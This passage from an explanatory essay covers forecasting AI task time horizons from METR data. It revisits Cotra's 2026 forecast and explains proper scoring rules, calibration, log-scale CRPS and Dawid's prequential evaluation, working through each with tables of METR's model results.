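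If the forecaster also gave weight to the saturating curve, which almost never reaches that horizon, the forecast would have no meaningful average date. The forecaster could still report the date by which the probability reaches 20% or 50%, so percentiles are usually a better summary than an average.

### What went wrong with Cotra's forecast

The last row of the worked example is close to Cotra's January forecast of 15, 24 and 40 hours. Cotra used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year instead of a simulation. The rule gave 20 hours, and Cotra then raised the median to 24.

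After METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, one more doubling would reach 24 hours, and even the long-run trend allowed more than one in the ten months left. In the footnotes to the March post, Cotra worked out what different growth rates would have implied in January:

| Models used to estimate growth | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 118 days | 43 hours |
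| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The January forecast went wrong in how it weighted these trends. Cotra had taken the 118-day doubling time "pretty seriously", but that trend's central projection of 43 hours was above the forecast's 80th percentile of 40 hours. If Cotra had given the trend a 50% chance, it alone would have put about a quarter of the probability above 43 hours, so the 80th percentile would have been above 43 hours too. Cotra had mostly ignored the 2025 figures because the rule of thumb was more familiar, and concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven.

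Cotra also made a smaller arithmetic mistake by counting growth from the start of January instead of from 24 November, when Opus 4.5 came out. Including those 38 days would have raised the projection by 13% at the long-run rate and by 25% at the 118-day rate.

The question also had a gap. Cotra's median was for the longest horizon METR would report, but her 80th percentile of 40 hours was a guess at the true horizon if METR could no longer measure it accurately, in which case nobody could look up the answer.

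Cotra's revised guess of more than 100 hours is roughly what a 3.5-month doubling time gives, starting from 12 hours in early February. Cotra also pointed out that, of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four in all six attempts. Another consideration was that people can split a month-long project into separate pieces more easily than an eight-hour task. AI agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them up, and the horizon would then grow faster than exponentially.

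The new measurement was only weak evidence of faster growth. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose by a factor of 2.2 in two and a half months. A 4.3-month doubling time predicts a factor of 1.5, and a seven-month doubling time predicts 1.3. With the errors assumed in the worked example, either trend could easily produce the observed jump. A forecaster who had given each trend a 50% chance would raise the faster one only to about 57%. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the example assumes, which weakens the evidence further.

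The measurement justified starting from a higher horizon, but most of the evidence for a shorter doubling time was already available in January, in the 2025 data. Judging by Faisal's November figure, Cotra may have overcorrected, though METR's tasks measure horizons this long poorly.

### Forecasts submitted as code

Cotra's forecast covered one date, and by March Cotra no longer believed it. A *scorable function* is a program that returns a predictive distribution for any question of a given type. The forecaster submits the program to a forecasting platform, which runs it whenever someone needs an answer. The platform scores each answer when the outcome is known.

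On forecasting sites such as Metaculus, people post probabilities for future events. A user who thinks an event becomes less likely as its deadline approaches has to keep lowering the probability by hand or write a bot to do it. Other users see each new number but not the rule behind it. A scorable function would show them the rule and what the forecast will be in six months if nothing else changes.

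The worked example, before it includes the seven-month trend, is short enough to submit this way:

$$\log_2 y(t) \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\log_2 5.33 + t/4.3,\;\; 0.76^2 + (0.019\,t)^2\big)$$

Here $y(t)$ is the record in hours, and $t$ is the number of months from the release of Opus 4.5 to that of the record holder. $\mathcal{N}$ is a normal distribution, with its mean before the comma and its variance after it. In the variance, the 0.76 term covers release dates, scatter and measurement error, and the 0.019 term covers uncertainty about the growth rate. For $t = 24$, the function gives a median of 255 hours, 20th and 80th percentiles of about 150 and 430 hours, and a 94% chance of more than 100 hours.

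The formula still uses the doubling time, but the platform scores only the distributions it produces. Two forecasters could use the same doubling time of 4.3 months but get different scores because they allow for different amounts of error. A more elaborate function could take other inputs, such as the required success rate or whether METR has changed its tasks, and return a different forecast for each case. One slowdown in AI progress could make all the later forecasts too high, so scoring the function on 24 monthly figures would not provide 24 independent tests.

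Some competitions already work in a similar way. On Kaggle, a site for data science contests, organisers test participants' models on hidden data, and the hedge fund Numerai scores submitted models on live market data. Neither accepts functions for general questions about the future.

One critic objected that most forecasters reason from particular stories that are hard to express as code, such as life expectancy following its recent trend until about 2030, then jumping by three years in rich countries when someone cures cancer, and by a year and a half in poor countries two years later. The reply was that nobody can score this forecast until the forecaster says how uncertain they are about the date and size of the jump. After that, a language model can write most of the code.

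A function that covers a hundred questions will usually be cruder than a hundred separate forecasts, but it can still be well calibrated if the forecaster makes its ranges wide enough. The idea's main advocate later became less enthusiastic, expecting people to ask language models for forecasts when they need them. On that view, evaluators should score the language model itself by its record across many questions.

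## Proper scoring rules and calibration

A platform that runs a scorable function needs a formula for grading its answers. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest candidate is the absolute error, which is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better for this score and every score below.

The trouble is that absolute error rewards exaggeration. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that some AI model will pass a certain test by June. Saying 70% gives an error of 0.3 if the event happens and 0.7 if it doesn't, which makes an expected error of 0.42. Saying 100% gives an expected error of only 0.30. If $q$ is the probability the forecaster believes and $p$ the one they state, the expected error is

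$$q(1-p) + (1-q)\,p = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its lowest point is always at one end. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting 100% if they think the event more likely than not, and 0% if they think it less likely. If most experts doubted that AI would reach some milestone, they would all report 0%, and nobody could tell those who thought the probability was 2% from those who thought it was 40%.

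The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, squares the error instead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a paper on testing AI agents as forecasters, give a short proof that this removes the incentive to exaggerate:

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)\,p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$. The other term, $(p-q)^2$, is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In the example, saying 70% now gives an expected score of 0.21 and saying 100% gives 0.30.

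A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other answer has a worse expected score. Because propriety concerns only the expected score, a forecaster who cares only about finishing first in a contest may still gain by exaggerating, since an extreme answer is more likely to beat everyone else's.

A case study in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) shows how far an improper rule can mislead. It used 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest, each based on five runs of a weather model. The real errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs suggested. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a bell curve, multiplied its width by various factors and looked for the factor with the best average score.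 Under four proper rules, the best factors were between 1.62 and 2.41. Under two improper rules, they were 0.05 and 0.02, which would mean forecasting the pressure with almost no uncertainty. One of the improper rules sounds reasonable, since it scores a forecast by the probability density at the value that occurred.

### Choosing a score for an AI question

Several proper rules are in common use. In the table, $y$ is the outcome, $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $(\cdot)^+$ replaces a negative number with zero.

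| Score | Formula | An AI question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | $(p-y)^2$ | Will METR's page show a horizon above 167 hours by the end of 2027? |
| Log | $-\ln p(y)$ | Which company's model will hold the record? |
| Quantile (pinball) loss | $(\mathbf{1}\{y \le r\} - \tau)(r - y)$ | What figure has an 80% chance of being at or above the record? |
| Interval | $(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)^+ + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)^+$ | Which range has a 60% chance of containing the record? |
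| CRPS | $\int \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{z \ge y\}\big)^2 dz$ | What will the record be? |

In the log score, $p(y)$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome $y$ that occurred, or the probability density at $y$ if the outcome is continuous. The log score suits very unlikely events, such as an AI catastrophe, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters.

Quantile loss scores a forecast $r$ of a single percentile at level $\tau$. For an 80th percentile forecast in hours, the loss is 0.8 for each hour the outcome is above $r$ and 0.2 for each hour it is below. Raising $r$ slightly reduces the loss if the outcome is higher and increases it if the outcome is lower. These effects balance, and expected loss is lowest, when the outcome has an 80% chance of being below $r$. Cotra's January 80th percentile for METR's final 2026 figure was 40 hours. The loss would be 0.4 if the final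 figure were 38 hours and 8 if it were 50.

The interval score adds the width of a range to a penalty for missing it. For a 60% range, $\alpha$ is 0.4, so each hour by which the outcome misses the range adds 5 to the score. Before it included the slower trend, the worked forecast for the end of 2026 had a 60% range of 23 to 59 hours. Uncertainty about the doubling time alone gave a range of 32 to 42 hours.

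| Range | Score if the record is 38 hours | Score if it is 60 hours | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 to 42 hours | 10 | 100 | 77 |
| 23 to 59 hours | 36 | 41 | 65 |

The last column assumes the worked forecast's probabilities are correct. The narrow range scores better if the record is 38 hours but worse on average.

The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, grades a whole distribution. For each threshold $z$, it takes the probability $F(z)$ that the forecaster gave to the record being at most $z$ hours and computes the Brier score for that yes-or-no question. It then integrates these scores over all thresholds. The result is in hours, and for a forecast of a single number it equals the absolute error, which is a sound way to score a median, though a bad way to score probabilities. For a simulated forecast, an evaluator can calculate the CRPS as the average distance from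 the simulated figures to the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of simulated figures.

A forecaster who gave zero probability to what happened gets an infinite log score but a finite continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS is therefore less sensitive to occasional misguided forecasts, though it may seem lenient in some settings. Confident people have often been badly wrong about AI, so evaluators of AI forecasts have to decide whether one very bad forecast should outweigh a long record of good ones.

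Evaluators can't calculate the CRPS for a forecast of when AI will reach a one-month horizon until it does, and a forecaster may think it never will. Evaluators can instead ask whether AI will reach it by the end of 2027, 2028 and so on, and calculate a Brier score at each deadline.

### An event that two groups thought unlikely

In one forecasting tournament, two groups gave an AI milestone probabilities of 2.3% and 8.6%, and then it happened.

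| Stated probability | Brier, event happened | Brier, if it had not | Log, event happened | Log, if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 | 3.77 | 0.02 |
| 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 | 2.45 | 0.09 |

Both Brier scores are close to 1, the worst possible. The gap between them is only 0.12 because it depends on the difference between the probabilities, which was about six percentage points. The gap in log scores depends on the ratio of the probabilities and is $\ln(8.6/2.3)$, or 1.32. If the groups had said 0.023% and 0.086%, the log scores would still differ by 1.32, but the Brier scores would differ by about 0.001.

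The gap in log scores is also the logarithm of the Bayes factor, as Gneiting and Raftery explain. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. Here, the event was 3.7 times as probable under the 8.6% forecast as under the 2.3% forecast. A reader who knew that one of the two figures was correct, and had thought them equally plausible, should now give 8.6% a 79% chance of being the correct one.

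A single outcome is weak evidence that one group is better at forecasting AI. An event with a true probability of 2.3% still happens about once in 43 tries, and someone who answered 90% to every question would have beaten both groups on this question. People are also more likely to bring up a question when its answer was surprising, which makes cautious forecasters look worse than they are.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's benchmark compares AI agents' forecasts with prices on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. They calculated that a statistical test needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent's true Brier score is 0.02 better than the market's. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes about four times as many. A comparison using questions about AI would probably need even more, because their outcomes are rarely independent.

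### Calibration without knowledge

With enough questions, an evaluator can split the average Brier score into parts. The method, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is to group the forecasts by stated probability. Let $p_k$ be the probability stated in group $k$, $n_k$ the number of forecasts in the group and $\bar y_k$ the share of them for which the event happened. $N$ is the total number of forecasts, and $\bar y$ is the share of events that happened overall. Then

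$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k - \bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar y_k - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Uncertainty depends only on the questions and is highest when half the events happen. Reliability measures calibration error, so lower is better. *Resolution*, in Murphy's formula, measures how well the forecaster separated events that happened from events that did not, so higher is better. This is unrelated to the resolution of a question, which is the official decision on how it turned out.

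In an example from *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), it rains every other day. One forecaster knows the pattern, another says 50% every day, and a third knows the pattern but is too cautious.

| Forecast on wet days | Forecast on dry days | Reliability | Resolution | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

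The person who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The cautious forecaster has a much better Brier score despite being miscalibrated. Likewise, someone who knew that about 30% of AI questions on a platform end in "yes" could answer 30% to every question and be well calibrated without reading any of them.

A forecaster can become calibrated without knowing the overall share of rainy days. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra imagine an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is badly wrong. But a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of weather. One way is to pick at random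 between two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 41%, with odds that make the past errors at those values tend to cancel whether or not it rains.

This forecaster has no knowledge of meteorology, so good calibration can't prove expertise. Foster and Hart conclude that evaluators should test experts by their Brier scores. They also show that anyone can repair poor calibration by replacing each 70% forecast, for example, with the share of earlier 70% forecasts that came true. Over a long enough sequence, this removes the calibration error from the Brier score and keeps the expert's ability to tell one case from another. Correcting AI forecasts this way would require a long record, and the correction would lag if the forecaster's bias changed as AI progress sped up.

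A calibration check can also fail to separate good forecasts of numbers from bad ones. The evaluator counts how often outcomes fall in each tenth of the forecast distribution, which should be about 10% of the time. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 rounds with four forecasters. One knew the correct distribution each time, one ignored current information and used the long-run distribution, and two made deliberate errors. All four passed the check. The paper recommends making forecasts as narrow as possible while keeping them calibrated, and ranking forecasters with proper scores, which account for both qualities.

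Proper scores can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters is better. In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart prove that if a forecaster's calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score, it also does so under every other bounded proper rule. The theorem does not cover the log score, which is unbounded. Proper rules can still disagree about which forecaster separates cases better. Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters whose ranking changes when the evaluator switches from the Brier score to another proper rule. An evaluator should therefore choose the rule before seeing the results.

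### Quantities that grow exponentially

When a time horizon doubles every few months, the choice of units matters as much as the choice of scoring rule. In a hypothetical example, two people forecast the record time horizon for two successive years, each giving one number per year, and the outcomes are 40 and 280 hours.

| | First year | Second year | Average error in hours | Average error in doublings |
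|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 40 | 280 | – | – |
| Forecaster A | 20 | 250 | 25 | 0.58 |
| Forecaster B | 38 | 200 | 41 | 0.28 |

A scores better in hours because the second year dominates the average. B scores better on a logarithmic scale, where being wrong by a factor of two counts the same in any year. Scoring in hours also treats errors in growth unevenly. If the outcome is 40 hours, a forecaster who expected one doubling too few is off by 20 hours, while a forecaster who expected one doubling too many is off by 40.

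Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with case counts. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, recommend taking logarithms of both the forecast and the outcome before calculating the CRPS. Using a close approximation to the CRPS, they compared scores with and without logarithms on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from seven models in 32 European locations. On the raw scale, a tenfold higher prediction of cases two weeks ahead was associated with a score about 7.5 times as large, so big countries and epidemic peaks dominated the averages. Taking logarithms removed most of this effect.

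Switching between the raw and log scales mostly preserved the models' order on any single forecast, but noticeably changed their order on average scores. Models that kept predicting growth after a peak were penalized most on the raw scale, while the log scale gave relatively more weight to missing the start of a new wave. The combined forecast from all the teams ranked first on both scales. For AI forecasts, log-scale scoring would similarly give proper credit to forecasters who spotted an acceleration while horizons were still short.

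Scoring forecasts of a quantity's logarithm is proper, because it only changes what the forecaster is predicting, but calculating the CRPS in hours and then taking the logarithm of the score is improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, that mistake gave the best expected score to a forecast whose spread was 10% too small. The log score avoids the problem, because the difference between two forecasters' log scores is the same whether the quantity is measured in hours or in doublings.

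### Language models that extrapolate too far

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) shows how much these choices can affect a conclusion, though it studies forecasts made by AI models rather than forecasts about AI. Merrill, Lee and Karger gave language models the start of a series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of later values. They measured each model's general ability with an index that combines results from many benchmarks.

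One test used 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 days of rising infections and forecast up to 210 days ahead, by which time an intervention had cut transmission. More capable models had worse continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy. They were better at detecting exponential growth and raised their upper percentiles to follow it. When the series rose linearly before dropping, the correlation was +0.61.

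The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, though Merrill and colleagues had picked those cases because the trend was known to have broken. Their measles data don't have this selection problem because they include every usable season in American states from 1928 to 1962. In the measles data, the correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal. Telling the models what the numbers measured helped with COVID-19 but not with hyperinflation. For a Brazilian series from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that currency reform might stabilise prices, but its median forecast was about seven million times too high.

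Brier scores led to the opposite conclusion from the CRPS. Merrill and colleagues turned the same forecasts of measles cases 16 weeks ahead into yes-or-no questions at nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual case counts. More capable models did better at all nine. The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so these models' worse CRPS must have come mostly from thresholds higher than almost any outbreak reached.

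Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a time horizon of 10,000 hours and the outcome is 100. At every threshold between those values, the Brier score is at least $0.1^2$, or 0.01, so over 9,900 hours the mistake adds at least 99 hours to the CRPS. On a scale of doublings, that minimum is only 0.07. The mistake would not affect the score on a question about whether the horizon will pass 50 hours.

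The measles results are more mixed than the paper's title, which says that more capable models make worse forecasts "when it matters most". Only 21% of outcomes 16 weeks ahead fell below the models' 90th percentiles, when 90% should have. The forecasts were usually too low, and more capable models came closer to the right coverage. Yet several of the more capable models had average scores above 100,000 cases, compared with about 400 for some of the best forecasters. A few enormous overestimates outweighed many small improvements in these averages, so scoring on a log scale might well change the ranking.

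Outliers can't explain everything, however. In a separate experiment with four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant raised the largest version's median CRPS 34-fold on simulated epidemics. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score that covers the whole distribution alongside any yes-or-no results. The log-scale CRPS would be a sensible addition for forecasts of time horizons, where the growth trend might also break.

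### What it would take to score a doubling time

All these formulas need an observed outcome $y$, but a doubling time is never observed and can only be compared with a later estimate. If a forecaster claimed that horizons double every 130 days, the error against METR's January 2026 estimates would be 66 days, 1 day or 41 days, depending on whether the comparison uses models since 2019, 2023 or 2024.

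Question writers can avoid this by naming the estimate in advance, for example "the doubling time for models since 2023 that METR gives in its first update of 2028". The forecaster can then give a distribution for that number and be scored on it with the CRPS.

Another option is to score the growth between two published horizons. Bosse and colleagues point out that if the starting value is fixed, the error in the logarithm of a forecast equals the error in the average growth rate multiplied by the time elapsed. Scoring on a log scale therefore already measures how accurate a forecast of growth is. If METR's record rose from 5 hours 20 minutes to 38 hours in twelve months, it would have doubled 2.8 times, or once every 4.2 months. But given the measurement errors assumed in the worked forecast, the true doubling time could be anywhere from 2.8 to 8.5 months.

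The outcome can also help decide between two doubling times, but only if each comes with a full predictive distribution. Suppose one forecaster assumes a doubling time of 4.3 months and another assumes seven months. Both start from 5 hours 20 minutes and allow a standard deviation of 0.76 doublings for scatter and error. A record of 38 hours after a year would favour the faster rate by about 3 to 1. With half that standard deviation, it would favour the faster rate by about 75 to 1.

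## Prequential evaluation, or scoring forecasts in sequence

AI companies release new models every few weeks, and a sensible forecaster revises after each one. The evaluator then has a string of forecasts to grade, each made with more information than the last. The British statistician Philip Dawid proposed a way of doing this in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) and called it the *prequential* approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". It works as a loop:

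1. The forecaster looks at the results so far and states a probability distribution for the next one.
2. The next result arrives.
3. The evaluator scores the forecast.
4. The forecaster revises the model, or leaves it alone, and the loop starts again.

At the end, the evaluator adds up the scores. The evaluator can score any statistical model this way, because an analyst can refit the model before each new result and read off a forecast. The same method works for a person with no stated method of forecasting, such as a meteorologist who gives a chance of rain every morning.

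Dawid's *prequential principle* is that an evaluator should consider only the forecasts a forecaster issued and what then happened. The evaluator should ignore the method that produced those forecasts and any forecasts it would have produced if events had gone differently.

*Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) gives an example of a test that the prequential principle excludes. In one model of a series of numbers, each number falls around half the previous one. In a second model, the numbers are independent and fall around 2. Suppose both models give the same forecast for the first number, and every number turns out to be 4. Both models then forecast each later number with a bell curve centred on 2 with variance 1, so their forecasts are identical throughout. But a statistician could also calculate how likely the latest number was, before any data arrived, to be 4 or higher. That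 probability is 0.027% under the first model and 2.3% under the second. The difference comes entirely from forecasts for histories that never happened, so a test based on it breaks the principle.

Applied to AI, the principle gives a theory of why time horizons grow the same score as a straight line drawn through a graph, if both assign the same probabilities to METR's next figure. Anyone who values a parameter because it may describe a real process will find this strict. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls the principle "rather vague" and "a meta-principle more than a principle", so he doesn't treat it as a law.

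An example in Dawid's lecture slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, shows why someone might accept such a strict approach. Suppose that all the measurements in a series share one unknown error, in addition to their individual errors. The analyst's estimate of the true mean never settles on the right value, even in a long series, because the shared error doesn't average out. But forecasts of the next measurement get closer and closer to the best possible ones, because that measurement will contain the shared error too. METR's horizons may also share an error, since they all depend on the same tasks. More results on those tasks wouldn't reveal the error, but someone forecasting METR's next figure wouldn't need to know it.

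### Why sequential scoring penalizes needless complexity

With the log score, the total has a second meaning. The probability of a whole series is the product of the probabilities of its members, each calculated after seeing the earlier ones. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) = -\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = -\log \int p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

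The integral is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability that the model gave to all the data, averaged over its parameter values $\theta$ with the weights $\pi(\theta)$ they had before any data came in. Bayesian statisticians already used it to compare models, and the identity means that they were, in effect, adding up the log scores of one-step forecasts. Dawid points out that the comparison makes sense even if nobody believes any of the models.

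Laplace's rule for coin tosses gives the outcomes heads, heads, tails successive probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4. Their log scores are 0.69, 0.41 and 1.39, which add up to 2.48, the logarithm of 12. This equals the log score for the whole sequence, which has a probability of 1/12 under the rule.

The same three tosses show how the total penalizes complexity. One model assumes the coin is fair, and a more flexible one allows any bias. Fitted after the fact, with the bias set to 2/3, the flexible model gives the sequence a probability of 0.148, against 0.125 for the fair-coin model. Scored in sequence, it gives only 0.083, because it had little data on the bias for its early forecasts and spread probability over values that fit the tosses poorly. If the coin really is biased, the flexible model eventually scores better. After eight heads in ten tosses, it gives the sequence about twice the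 probability that the fair-coin model does.

A growth curve with an adjustable ceiling is penalized for its extra parameter in the same way. Until the data can locate the ceiling, its forecasts have to spread probability over plateaus at many heights, and it loses points each time the horizon passes one of them. The evaluator therefore doesn't need a separate rule to limit the number of parameters. But the size of the penalty depends on the prior $\pi(\theta)$, which matters most in the early rounds, and with a dozen models to forecast, those rounds make up a large part of the total score.

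Prequential scores differ from the leave-one-out scores that the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data used to compare its four curves. Both methods predict each result from others, but *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* notes that prequential forecasters never use the future to predict the past. A leave-one-out test uses results from 2025 to help predict those from 2024, and vice versa. Dawid's abstract for a talk called *Prequential Analysis* describes this as an indirect bias that sequential forecasting avoids.

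### Two trends scored on METR's 2025 results

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) reported two trends that METR could choose from, a doubling time of 212 days since 2019 and one of 104 days for the models of 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) later rounded these to seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

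The calculation below, which is not METR's, scores the two trends and a third forecast of no change on four models that raised the record later that year. Each forecast starts from the latest record, beginning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes in February 2025, and extends it to the next model's release date. The result is the center of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, so the 95% range is about a factor of two either way. All the horizons come from METR's original task suite, as METR listed them in January 2026.

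| Model | Days since previous model | Seven-month trend, median | Four-month trend, median | METR's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 51 | 66 min | 75 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5 | 113 | 136 min | 179 min | 138 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 104 | 194 min | 249 min | 173 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 176 min | 178 min | 289 min |

If $e$ is the error in doublings, the log score works out as $0.23 + 2e^2$:

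| Model | No change | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.32 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Total (from unrounded scores) | 3.94 | 2.50 | 2.93 |

The seven-month trend wins by 0.43, or odds of about 1.5 to 1. This is surprising because the horizon rose from 56 to 289 minutes in 273 days, doubling every 115 days. But most of the growth came in two jumps, to o3 after 51 days and to Opus 4.5 after five. The two trends give nearly the same forecast over such short gaps, so neither gains much on the other. They differ most over the two long gaps, when growth happened to be slow. Both forecasters also restart from each new record, so their later forecasts don't reflect how far they had already fallen behind.

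Other reasonable ways of doing the calculation give different winners:

| Change to the calculation | Leader | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seven-month | 1.5 to 1 |
| The faster trend doubles every 104 days | Seven-month | 2.6 to 1 |
| METR never measures GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Four-month | 1.8 to 1 |
| METR's newer task suite, with o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 | Four-month | 1.6 to 1 |
| Forecasters re-estimate the line's level from all results so far | Four-month | 1.4 to 1 |
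| Forecasters never revise their March 2025 forecasts | Four-month | 16 to 1 |

Only the last row looks like strong evidence, and it counts much of the same evidence four times. All four unrevised forecasts start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 56 minutes. If that figure was too low, all four results will look surprisingly high, and each will count against the slower trend. In the row above, the forecasters use the same starting figure and the same four results, but they correct the level of the line as they go and widen their ranges to allow for error in that level, and the odds drop to 1.4 to 1.

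A single forecast over a longer period distinguishes the trends much better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on METR's newer suite. About thirteen and a half months later, in April 2026, the seven-month trend implied 3.8 hours and the four-month trend about 10. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, give METR's highest estimate for a model released that month as 17.4 hours. With the wider spread of 0.76 doublings from the earlier worked forecast, that estimate favours the four-month trend by about 40 to 1. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable, but even 10 hours would have favoured it by 5 to 1. Longer forecasts help because the two trends' predictions move further apart every month, while the error in a single measurement need not grow. Evaluators studying growth rates should therefore collect forecasts for a year ahead as well as for the next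 release.

### Testing one forecaster at a time

Total scores only rank forecasters against each other. To check one forecaster alone, the evaluator can use the *probability integral transform*, the probability the forecaster gave to results lower than the actual one. If METR's figure lands at the forecaster's 80th percentile, the transform is 0.8. When a forecaster's distributions are correct, these values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Dawid and Vovk show that this holds whatever process generates the data, so the evaluator can run the test without knowing that process.

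The no-change forecaster's values for the four models were 0.93, 0.87, 0.74 and 0.93, a total of 3.47 out of a possible 4. The list contains only models that beat the previous record, so none of these values could have been below 0.5. Four numbers drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1 reach a total that high about 5% of the time. Without allowing for the 0.5 minimum, the figure would be about 0.3%, which would overstate the evidence against the forecaster.

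Dawid and Vovk also describe a betting game that tests a forecaster. A gambler starts with £1 and bets on each result at the odds implied by the forecaster's probabilities, without ever risking debt. If the probabilities are right, every bet is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the forecaster's probabilities.

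A gambler can bet against a forecaster by using a rival's forecasts. After each result, the gambler's money is multiplied by the probability density the rival gave that result, divided by the density the forecaster gave it. A gambler who started with £1 and used the seven-month trend to bet against the no-change forecaster would have had £1.83 after o3, £3.37 after GPT-5, £3.95 after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and £4.23 after Opus 4.5. If the no-change forecasts were correct, the chance of reaching £4.23 would be at most 24%. Using the four-month trend to bet against the seven-month trend would have turned £1 into £1.35 after o3 and £0.65 by the end.

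The gambler's winnings are the difference in log scores in another form. An ordinary significance test assumes that the statistician fixed the number of observations in advance, but a gambler can stop at any point, or carry on after a promising start, and the limit still holds. This is useful for AI forecasts, because nobody knows how many more models METR will measure. *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis* (2023) restates Dawid's idea as a rule for tests based on betting.

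### Few releases, shared errors and missing models

Dawid's favourite example of a good forecaster was a meteorologist in Chicago. *Verification of internal risk measure estimates* (2014) reproduces the meteorologist's track record of 2,820 twelve-hour forecasts from 1972 to 1976 and finds its quality beyond doubt. AI forecasters have no comparable track record. Suppose a record-breaking model came out every 90 days, and the seven-month and four-month forecasters started afresh from each record. If one of them was right, its expected lead over the other would reach 20 to 1 after about 15 releases, or nearly four years.

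Even those 15 results would share some of their errors, since all the models attempt the same tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range from one to four hours, where the leading models of 2025 were. A few unusually easy tasks in that range could have raised the results of several successive models.

Sequential forecasting deals with part of this problem. A forecaster who has seen GPT-5's result can take it into account when forecasting the next model, so a good forecaster's errors shouldn't follow a pattern. This no longer holds if the forecaster answers twenty questions about AI on the same day, before any of them resolves, because a single speedup in AI progress could make most of the answers wrong in the same direction.

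METR also decides which models enter the series. It prioritizes models used to assess risks from AI autonomy, and sometimes measures one out of curiosity. Leaving out GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reversed the result of the worked example, even though the model held the record for only five days, counting by release date. METR's choices can have this effect even if they are unbiased.

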